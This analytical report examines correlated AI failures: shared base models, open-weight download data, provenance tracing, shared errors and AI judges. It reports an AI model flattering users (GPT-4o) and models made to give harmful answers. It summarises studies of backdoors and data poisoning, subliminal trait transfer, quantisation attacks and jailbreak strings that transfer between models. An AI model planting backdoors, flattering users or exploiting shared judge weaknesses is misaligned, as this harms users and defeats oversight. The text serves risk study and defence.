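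Both methods can miss a rare common cause. If all 1,000 firms fail together on one day in 1,000, there is about a 70% chance that a full year passes without such a day. The records for that year would look like those of 1,000 independent firms. A test on shared questions would also miss the cause if it were an update not yet released.

### A model of a fleet that shares one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this kind of reasoning to a fleet of AI agents. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, although the monograph presents only their own views. They split the harm that each agent does in one episode of work into two parts:

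harm of agent k = a_k × J + ξ_k

J is a common shock, such as a bad model update or a malicious prompt that works on every agent. It equals M with probability q and zero otherwise. The number a_k is the agent's exposure to the shock. The last term, ξ_k, covers the agent's own mishaps, which are independent of other agents' mishaps and average μ.

To measure bad outcomes, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average harm in a chosen share of the worst cases. Call that share s. They prove that if the average exposure is 1 and the shock is no more frequent than s, the expected shortfall per agent approaches a fixed floor as the fleet grows:

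floor = M × q/s + μ

In their example, M is 1, the shock occurs in 3% of episodes, s is 5% and μ is 0.15. The shock accounts for three-fifths of the worst cases, so the floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the expected harm is only 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, so adding agents had not lowered the figure. If each agent instead had a separate shock, with the same frequency and severity, the expected harm would still be 0.18, but in a very large fleet the worst cases would also average close to 0.18.

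In a second simulation, Nagaraj and Lee calculated the reserve needed to cover the recoverable losses of customer-service agents at the 99% level. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256, the reserve per agent was $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model. Raising the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80 did not breach any of the limits on harm in a single episode, so an inspector who looked only at individual episodes would have seen no reason for concern.

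Failures can also spread from one agent to the next. In the monograph's model of contagion, the spread depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises on average. If that number is below one, an outbreak dies out. At 1.2, a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet, and at 2 it reaches about 80%. Running different models can help, because an attack written for one may not work on another.

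Using different models may not prevent correlated harm if agents copy one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet with no common shock and no shared model, in which each agent's harm averages μ before copying, and copying adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm. The fleet's average harm is then μ/(1 − λ). With μ at 0.15, it is about 0.17 when λ is 0.1 and 0.375 when λ is 0.6. If all the agents defer to their peers more under stress, their harm rises together. They acknowledge that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents do this.

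All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative. The most important one, the probability of a common shock, is also the hardest to estimate, since a fleet's history may contain one such event or none. Some conclusions also follow closely from the assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee argue that human review cannot reduce irreversible harm, but their model assumes that review comes too late to stop the harmful action. They concede that the result weakens if reviewers can sometimes block the action.

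The theorem about the floor also assumes that the shock reaches the agents. It does not show that sharing a model causes this. Companies fine-tune their models, write their own instructions and add their own checks, and any of these might stop a fault from spreading. If they made half the agents immune, the average exposure would fall to 0.5, and the floor in the example would drop from 0.75 to 0.45.

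## How widely smaller models are used and how shared flaws spread

A fault in a model can cause simultaneous failures only in products that contain the model, and only if the fault survives each company's changes to its copy. Nobody keeps a register of such products, so the best substitute is the download record of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### Which models people download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models released since ChatGPT. By March 2026 these models had reached 2.04 billion downloads, six times the total of a year earlier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of all downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone accounted for a third of all downloads.

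Nearly all models with fewer than 10 billion parameters fall below the EU's higher threshold. Many exceed the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which a model with just over a billion parameters reaches when trained on 15 trillion tokens.

The table gives some of the most downloaded models of various sizes, as of May 2026.

| Model | Parameters | Downloads | EU, 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 2 billion | 207 million | below |
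| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5 billion | 175 million | below |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 152 million | below |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 134 million | below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 25 million | below |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 22 million | below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 21 million | above |

DeepSeek-R1 is below the threshold despite its size because the rule of thumb counts only the parameters used for each token, which number 37 billion. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

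Language models are only part of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) covered 851,000 models of every kind and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, which would keep it below the EU's lower threshold even if its developer had trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The mean was about 20 billion because a few very large models raised it. In a sample of the most popular models, text generators made up 22% of downloads and text encoders 33%. An encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers that a search engine or a filter can compare with other lists. If a popular encoder treated "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as unrelated, searches of medical records could miss patients in every product that used it, and few people would suspect that an AI model was the cause.

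Download counts are a poor measure of deployments, though, and can be too high or too low. Lambert and Brand's figures include every request for a model's files, whether from a person or from a program that fetches the model for a nightly test. Small models are convenient for testing, which is one reason a 1.5-billion-parameter model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, an obsolete model that the popular program vLLM downloads automatically for its own tests. They count at most one download per user per day and exclude models more than a year old from many of their results.

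Download counts can understate how widely a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and then serves a million customers counts as a single download. Hugging Face's counts also miss the copies kept by cloud services and the traffic on other platforms. Some models never appear on a platform. Apple, for instance, has shipped a language model inside its operating systems since 2024, and the first version had about 3 billion parameters. Even for the models it hosts, Hugging Face knows little about how they are used after download. The fields described in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, include a model's name, task, date, likes and downloads, but not the products that contain it.

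### Which models do the work

Usage looks quite different when measured by the amount of text that models process. The service OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies' models. According to Lambert and Brand, two very large DeepSeek models accounted for up to 76% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's leading open-weight models in June 2025. By January 2026, a 309-billion-parameter model from the phone maker Xiaomi had 27%, a month after its release.

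*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that small open-weight models were losing share to medium and large ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models. It also notes that OpenRouter's data cover only requests sent over the internet, not models that people run on their own machines. Total use of small models may therefore have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

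Lambert and Brand argue that all the available usage data follows the same trends as downloads. That seems right for the rise of Chinese models, their main interest, but not for model size, where usage and downloads show opposite patterns.

Most use probably doesn't involve open-weight models. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work in which proprietary models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, by OpenAI's count, and Epoch AI's estimates put both GPT-4 and GPT-5 above 10^25 FLOP. The EU's stricter rules therefore already cover some of the most widely used models, which weakens the claim that mass use mostly falls outside them. The claim is stronger in California. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is about right, the model was below the state's threshold even though hundreds of millions of people could use it.

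Proprietary companies also sell cheaper models for routine work, often without publishing their training compute. Puri compares GPT-4, which cost $120 per million output tokens in early 2023, with GPT-4.1, which does about as well on many tests at roughly a fifteenth of the price. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of this work goes to models below 10^25 FLOP.

OpenRouter's token counts are a better guide to aggregate risk than downloads, because they reflect how much a model is used. But they are a poor guide to correlated risk, since a model that processes 1% of all tokens could still be part of thousands of products.

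The number of derivatives gives some idea of how many products share a model. Lambert and Brand report that 69% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 came from Alibaba's Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. The leader changes quickly. The French company Mistral had 57% in December 2023, and Meta had 44% in August 2024. But existing products don't disappear when developers switch models, so older models may have more users than their share of new derivatives suggests.

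These shares also exaggerate how far one flaw could spread. Qwen is a family of models with separate parameters, so a defect in the 8-billion-parameter model may not exist in the 0.6-billion-parameter one. A flaw in training data shared by the whole family could spread further. Many derivatives are also just hobby experiments. Lambert and Brand include any derivative with more than five downloads, so their count shows what developers like to build on but is weak evidence of how many people use the results.

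### How a product loses track of its base model

Suppose a software company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on recordings of calls to dental clinics and publishes the result. A volunteer quantises it so that it runs on an ordinary laptop. A second company builds the compressed copy into a booking system, which a clinic buys. If someone discovers a flaw in Meta's original model, can the clinic find out that its booking system is affected?

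Meta's licence makes derivatives of Llama 3.1 easier to trace, because it requires their names to start with "Llama" and requires products to display "Built with Llama". Most Qwen models come with a standard open-source licence that has no such naming rule, and developers now build on Qwen more often than on Llama.

The fine-tuned model's own files may also record its parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reconstructs family trees from the model's configuration file, which often stores the parent's name, and the structured header of its description page. In the study, the two sources never disagreed when both listed a parent. But the configuration entry is sometimes missing or incomplete, and developers' record-keeping habits vary widely.

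*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) measured how often a model's base model can be identified from its description alone. The test covered 2,055 derivatives, nearly all of them fine-tuned models. A simple program that searched the descriptions for model names, with the structured header removed, found the right base model in 54% of cases. A statistical method that used known links between models instead of the descriptions ranked the right one first in 44%. The success rate for models in general could be lower, because such a test can include only derivatives whose parent is already known.

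Quantisation adds another step between a model's developer and its users. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. Quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Hugging Face has no single standard label for them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, had to search names and tags for terms such as "4bit". Lambert and Brand leave many repackaged copies out of their derivative counts. That makes sense for measuring which base models developers prefer, but it understates how far a flaw spreads, because a clinic that runs a compressed copy of a flawed model still has the flaw.

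Once the model is inside the booking system, there may be no public page about it. The clinic knows who sold it the software, but the seller may know only where it downloaded a file. If the base model's name had an independent 80% chance of being passed on at each of the three hand-offs between the first company and the clinic, the clinic would learn the name about half the time.

A model's mistakes sometimes show which model it was derived from. In 2024, a small American team released Llama 3-V, a model that could interpret images, as its own work. Developers in Beijing noticed that it could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, which they had trained their own model to do using unpublished scans. It also made the same errors as their model. Two members of the American team apologised, and Llama 3-V was taken down.

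Researchers have tried to turn this kind of investigation into a general method. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compares 18 image generators, including five that the researchers made by merging others. Each model generated images for the same 400 captions, and the researchers checked whether models with similar fingerprints were also close relatives in the documented family tree. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. That is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but far too loose for deciding which products to recall.

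### Flaws that pass from parent to derivative

A flaw can enter a base model through its training text, most of which comes from the open internet. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of deliberately poisoned training data. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and included documents that taught each model to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. A flaw that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears is called a backdoor.

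The study found that a few hundred documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, so that poisoning would get harder as models grew. By the rule of thumb, training the largest model took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so none of the models would have reached even the EU's lower threshold.

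The researchers tested for gibberish, which is only a nuisance, because it is easy to measure. They did not establish whether the same number of documents would be enough for much larger models or for more dangerous behaviour. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses and into the training set. The main result concerns how a flaw gets into a base model, and whether the flaw then reaches the dental clinic depends on how well it survives further training.

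An experiment in *BadNets* suggests that a backdoor can survive when a model is adapted to a new task. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained an image model to recognise American road signs and gave it a backdoor triggered by a small mark on the sign. They then adapted the model to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers on clean data, as a company with a small budget might do. The mark still reduced the Swedish version's accuracy by about 25% on average, because the earlier layers that detected it had not been retrained.

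For language models, the best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models tested. Safety training may therefore work better on smaller models, but it is meant to change how a model behaves. A company that fine-tunes a model on dental appointments has no reason to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about.

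A base model's good properties may not survive fine-tuning or compression. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once someone compresses it by quantisation. A clean test result for the base model therefore doesn't show that its derivatives are free of flaws. If the test does find a flaw, the maker of every derivative has a reason to check for it.

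### Traits that pass through training data

Two models can also share a trait because one supplied training examples for the other. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can happen even when the trait is not visible in the examples.

Researchers told a language model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. This training data never mentioned owls, yet the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a more worrying version, the numbers came from a model that earlier training had made malicious. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but models trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to innocent questions nearly 10% of the time.

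When teacher and student came from different base models, the effect mostly vanished. A little algebra shows why a common origin matters. Call the base model's parameters θ, and suppose the teacher's parameters are θ + d, where d is a small change that carries the trait. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by roughly J × d. J is a table of numbers that describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student also starts at θ and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its parameters change by

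step = η × Jᵀ × J × d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step points the same way as d, multiply the two together. The result is η × |J × d|², which can never be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards it nor away. This holds whatever the input is about, so lists of numbers will do. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

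The proof covers one small training step, while real training takes many. The experiments used data from a single teacher, but companies often mix examples from many sources, which may dilute the effect. Still, a company could easily meet the conditions for the effect. Because so many derivatives come from one family, it could buy training examples written by someone else's derivative and use them on its own copy of the same base model.

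Family trees of models would not show this connection, because they record which parameters a developer started from but usually not who wrote the training examples. Those examples are also getting harder to inspect. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025.

### Attacks rehearsed on a relative

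An attacker who wants to get past a product's safeguards usually has to find a working prompt by trial and error, and the company may notice the attempts. With an open-weight model, the attacker can search for a working prompt on a private machine, with full access to the parameters. If the prompt also works on related models, the attacker can prepare an attack on a product that uses one of them without first testing prompts on the product.

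In 2023, Zou and colleagues used Vicuna, an open-weight model, to search automatically for strings of characters that made it answer requests it would normally refuse, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked most of the time on GPT-3.5 and about half the time on GPT-4, but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. One explanation they offered for the difference is that Vicuna's developers had made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on users' conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT.

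Companies have improved their defences since then, and later evidence for transfer is weaker. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried strings of this type across 13 open-weight models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. A successful attack on one model therefore does not prove that related models are vulnerable. The danger should be greatest when a product is nearly identical to a public model, such as Llama 3.1 8B with a company's logo and a page of instructions added, because attackers can practise on almost the same system.

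Nagaraj and Lee assumed a probability for a common shock, such as a malicious prompt, when they modelled fleets of agents. The experiments suggest that this probability depends heavily on how closely the agents' models are related and on what each company has added, so a single figure for all products "based on Llama" would mean little.

### Shared hosts and suppliers

Models can also fail together when the systems that run them fail. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program that overloaded the systems managing its servers. ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. Every product that depended on that interface was affected at the same time, whichever OpenAI model it used.

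Competing AI services can fail together if they rely on the same supplier. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up roughly a fifth of the world's websites, began to fail at about 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025. Many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude, so a business that paid for both in case one failed could have lost access to both. Most traffic was back by 14:30, and Cloudflare reported normal service at 17:06.

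Cloudflare later traced the failure to a settings file for a machine-learning system that tells human visitors from bots. A database change doubled the file's size, pushing it over a fixed limit in the software that read it, and that software crashed across the network. A bot detector is the sort of narrow system that compute thresholds leave out, although the fault here was in the ordinary software around the detector, not in how it classified visitors.

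Outages like these are a weak argument for lowering compute thresholds, because they can hit large and small models alike. They are a better reason to find out who depends on whom, the main theme of *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a recent study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. The researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026. Of these, 36 were Zurich executives and 14 were outside specialists, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026).

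The study distinguishes concentration, in which many organisations rely on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, from correlation, in which apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share similar data, design or decision logic. Failures caused by concentration are usually obvious because a service stops. Correlated errors may emerge slowly, through insurance claims, complaints and lawsuits at companies with no obvious connection. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announcement warns that such failures could spread across entire industries.

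The researchers sort AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how widely losses could spread:

- Limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover.
- Losses with identifiable causes that can strike many companies at once.
- Errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision.
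- Systemic risks whose causes and scale are almost impossible to determine in advance.

A risk can move between zones as more companies adopt a system or as controls improve. The dental booking system might start in the first zone when three clinics use it and reach the second when three thousand do, with no change to the model.

Such a move would force the clinics' insurer to hold larger reserves. As Cueto reports, the study suggests watching for higher premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. It also raises the possibility that governments could help cover the very largest losses, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters. It advises companies to map their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers, and to test whether they can override the system, switch to another or carry on without it.

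As Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains, the study looks at emerging weaknesses and does not measure how often they cause failures or what those failures cost. Nearly three quarters of the interviewees worked for one insurer, which knows a lot about accumulating losses and has a commercial interest in them. The study's main example of a shared dependency, the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024, had nothing directly to do with AI. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people in insurance take the problem seriously, and they offer a sensible way of classifying it. However, they can't establish the probability of a common shock, which was also missing from Nagaraj and Lee's model.

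### Repair and recall

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can spread a flaw to all users with one update and repair it for all of them with another. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and users did not have to do anything.

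Central repair has limits. Business customers can often stay on a particular version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change without warning, and a correction to the newest version won't reach them until they switch. The company may also be slow to notice a fault, or may disagree that it is one. But it knows which customers use which version, so it can at least write to them.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such list. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but released parameters have "no undo button", as CFG puts it. Even users of a derivative model who want the correction cannot simply install it. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base model, then quantise and test the result, and the company that did the original work may have lost the training examples or gone out of business.

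Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular small image generator from 2022, remained available after its publisher, Runway, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, because other users uploaded replacements. Two of these replacements came second and fifth in Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created over the following year, with 3.5% of downloads between them. That figure doesn't include copies people already had on their own computers.

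The difference in cost between a model the developer hosts and copies held by each product depends on how quickly people update. In a hypothetical example, a flaw costs each of 1,000 products $1,000 a day, and the developer has a correction ready after three days. If the developer hosts the model, the losses stop then, at $3 million. If each product has its own copy, and half of those still uncorrected get the correction every 30 days, the losses total about $46 million, most of them after the correction is ready. If 100 of the products never get it, they alone would keep losing $36.5 million a year.

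Local copies keep working when a central service fails. The OpenAI outage would not have affected a clinic running its own model, and no supplier can send that clinic a faulty update overnight. A thousand separate copies may be safer than one central service when a risk arrives suddenly and passes in a few hours, but they are worse when the flaw is in the model's parameters.

If the twelve pharmacy chains with a common base model all use a version that its developer hosts, one correction fixes the confusion between the two medicines at every chain by the next morning. If each chain has fine-tuned its own copy, the first to discover the error can correct its own assistant but may not know that the other eleven need the same correction.

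## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A pharmacy chain could protect itself against a flaw in one base model by buying an assistant built on another, but only if the two models make different mistakes. If unrelated models often get the same questions wrong, products with no shared components can still fail together, and a map of who uses which base model would not reveal that risk.

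### How to measure shared mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If their errors were still independent but each model were right only half the time, they would agree on 50%.

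Researchers can therefore take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. If a question has one right option and three wrong ones, models that choose at random among the wrong options will match a third of the time.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that ignores which wrong answer each model gives. It compares how often all the models fail with how often they would all fail if their errors were independent:

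ratio = share of cases on which every model fails / product of the models' failure rates

If two models each fail on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both would fail on 1% of cases. If both actually fail on 5%, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 5.

The ratio depends heavily on the models' accuracy. For two models with the same failure rate p and correlation r, it equals 1 + r × (1 − p)/p. With r at 0.1, it is about 11 if each model fails on 1% of cases, but only 1.2 if each fails on 30%. A high ratio may therefore mean that two very accurate models share a few failures.

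Both measures are needed. The rate at which two pharmacies are both wrong doesn't show how often they give the same wrong answer. A customer who hears the same wrong dose twice will probably believe it, whereas two different answers would at least reveal a problem. But a count of matching wrong answers doesn't show how often both pharmacies are wrong.

### Language models on multiple-choice tests

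The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' answers on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. HELM's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten, so random choices would match less often on Hugging Face's.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
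| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same answer when both are wrong, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same answer if wrong choices were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs above the random level | 97.5% | 100% |
| Increase if the developer is the same | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if the architecture is the same | no data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both models are more accurate | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

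The increases come from a regression that estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant. The last row compares two models of average accuracy with two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. On HELM, that difference in accuracy had about six times the effect of having the same developer.

Some close matches were easy to explain. Two Llama models, one of which Meta had extended to handle images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between these two, but the two models may have an undisclosed common origin. If so, their match is not an example of unrelated models converging.

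They also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and later used the ratings to simulate a job market. They counted the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is harder to interpret than the leaderboard results because both models' errors depend on the same human rating. If the human rated a CV too harshly, both models would appear too generous.

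### Whether better models err more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA uses the probability a language model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. Observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same average accuracy would agree if they spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. If chance agreement is 0.82 and observed agreement is 0.91, the score is 0.5.

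Comparing only two models' top choices can exaggerate their differences when the options have similar probabilities. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ, but their probabilities are nearly identical.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band. They excluded comparisons between models from the same developer, so that distillation or further training within one company would not distort the result. Average similarity was higher in the more accurate bands.

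If this pattern is real, correlated error is not limited to small models. A company that replaces a small model with a leading one should get fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may also occur at its competitors. Joint failures could still become less common. For example, if two small models each fail on 30% of cases and their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.2, they fail together on about 13% of cases. Two better models that each fail on 10% of cases, with r at 0.5, fail together on 5.5%.

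Correlated mistakes are therefore a reason to watch widely used models of any size. The case for paying special attention to small models depends more on how many products contain them and how little scrutiny they receive.

### AI models as judges

Shared mistakes also weaken the common and cheap safeguard of having one AI model check another's work. A model that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, with each judge's answers replacing the answer key, and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models. Each also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were incorrect.

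Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The largest Qwen judge, with 72 billion parameters, marked 71% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

The bias extended beyond a judge's own family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 even after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. This does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks. To test that directly, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

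Adding more judges may not solve the problem. The Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, warns that when several agents share a weakness, their agreement looks like confirmation. A company that records only how often its checkers agree could mistake a shared failure for a sign of reliability.

### Commercial systems on the same cases

Many leaderboard models may have few real users. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems, using an audit of services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ between 2020 and 2022. In each test, three competing services processed the same faces, recordings or reviews.

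The table gives four of the eleven datasets. The expected figures are the product of the three error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All fail, if independent | All fail, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Chinese takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
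| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 2%, 2.5%, 8% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 |

In all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The spoken commands had by far the highest ratio but the fewest joint failures of the four, because the services were so accurate on them. In many of the datasets, the other two services also failed on about half of the cases that the best one got wrong, so a customer would often have gained nothing by trying them.

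Improvements to one service did little to help these customers. When a service improved from one year to the next, both competitors had also failed on 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but on only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's review classifier, for example, began to correctly classify 78 reviews that all three services had misclassified. It also began to misclassify 78 others that both competitors were getting wrong, so the number of reviews that all three got wrong did not change.

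Toups and colleagues made a similar comparison between AI and doctors, using 656 photographs of skin lesions diagnosed by biopsy. Two dermatologists tended to be right and wrong on the same photographs even more than two AI models did. Dermatologists' judgements are therefore already correlated before a hospital replaces them with AI, so comparing AI with perfectly independent judgements would exaggerate the added risk.

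The models did differ from the doctors in which patients they failed. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often for patients with the darskest skin than if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often for those with the lightest skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. These results justify larger comparisons, but with only two models and two doctors, they do not establish how AI and doctors differ in general.

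### Easy and hard questions

Two models can share many errors without any common flaw if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has 250 hard questions, each of which either model has a 70% chance of getting wrong, and 750 easy ones, where that chance is 1 in 30. Suppose also that the two models' errors are independent within each group.

| Questions | Number | Errors by each model | Both wrong |
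|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 250 | 175 | 122.5 |
| Easy | 750 | 25 | 0.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | about 123 |

An evaluator who doesn't know which questions are hard sees two models that each fail on 20% of the test. If their errors were independent, the models would be expected to share 40, but they share about 123, or 3.1 times as many. To the evaluator, the correlation r appears to be 0.52.

Difficulty alone could explain the results of Toups and colleagues only if about a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as the average, roughly as in the example. They consider that extreme, and point out that the services sometimes all failed on faces whose emotion human annotators easily agreed on.

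Some wrong answers can also be more tempting than others. Suppose each question on a four-option test has one wrong option that attracts 75% of all mistakes, while the other two attract 15% and 10%. When two independent models were both wrong, they would then give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²). Kim and colleagues found the same average on HELM, and they acknowledge that their measure ignores such differences.

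Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. However, the two models in the example above are no more alike on the hard questions than on the easy ones, and they look correlated only because the two kinds of question are mixed together.

### A baseline that allows for difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates how likely each model is to answer each question correctly:

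chance of success = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how much ability helps on that question. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, and a result of zero gives 50%. If a is 1, a model with ability 1 has an 84% chance of success when d is 0 and a 31% chance when d is −1.5.

For multiple-choice tests, they treated every answer option as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong option could be rated as difficult. They then subtracted each predicted chance from the actual result and measured how strongly the differences correlated between models. Any remaining correlation could not be due to ability or difficulty as the method defines them.

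When they gave every item the same difficulty, most models still appeared strongly correlated. Letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations sharply on both leaderboards, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the study it challenges, by Kim and colleagues.

Toups and colleagues argue that when every system fails someone, the harm is the same whether the case is inherently hard or the systems share a weakness. But the remedy depends on the cause. If three services fail on a recording because of loud background noise, buying a fourth will probably not help. If they fail because all three learned from recordings of the same accent, a service with different training data might help.

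### How similar models can hide their similarity

Difficulty estimates can hide correlation between models because they come from those same models' mistakes. If ten copies of one model all answer the same 80 questions correctly and the same 20 wrongly, the method can rate the 80 as extremely easy and the 20 as extremely hard. It would then predict every result almost perfectly and leave no correlation to find, although the models are identical. If an unrelated model were added and answered 10 of the 20 correctly, the method could no longer treat those 10 as hard for every model, and the copies' shared weakness would start to show.

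Jo and colleagues tested this with programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They began with 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. The forests showed almost no excess correlation when analysed alone, but their similarity became visible as the researchers added other types of model. The same happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and gradually added those of other companies.

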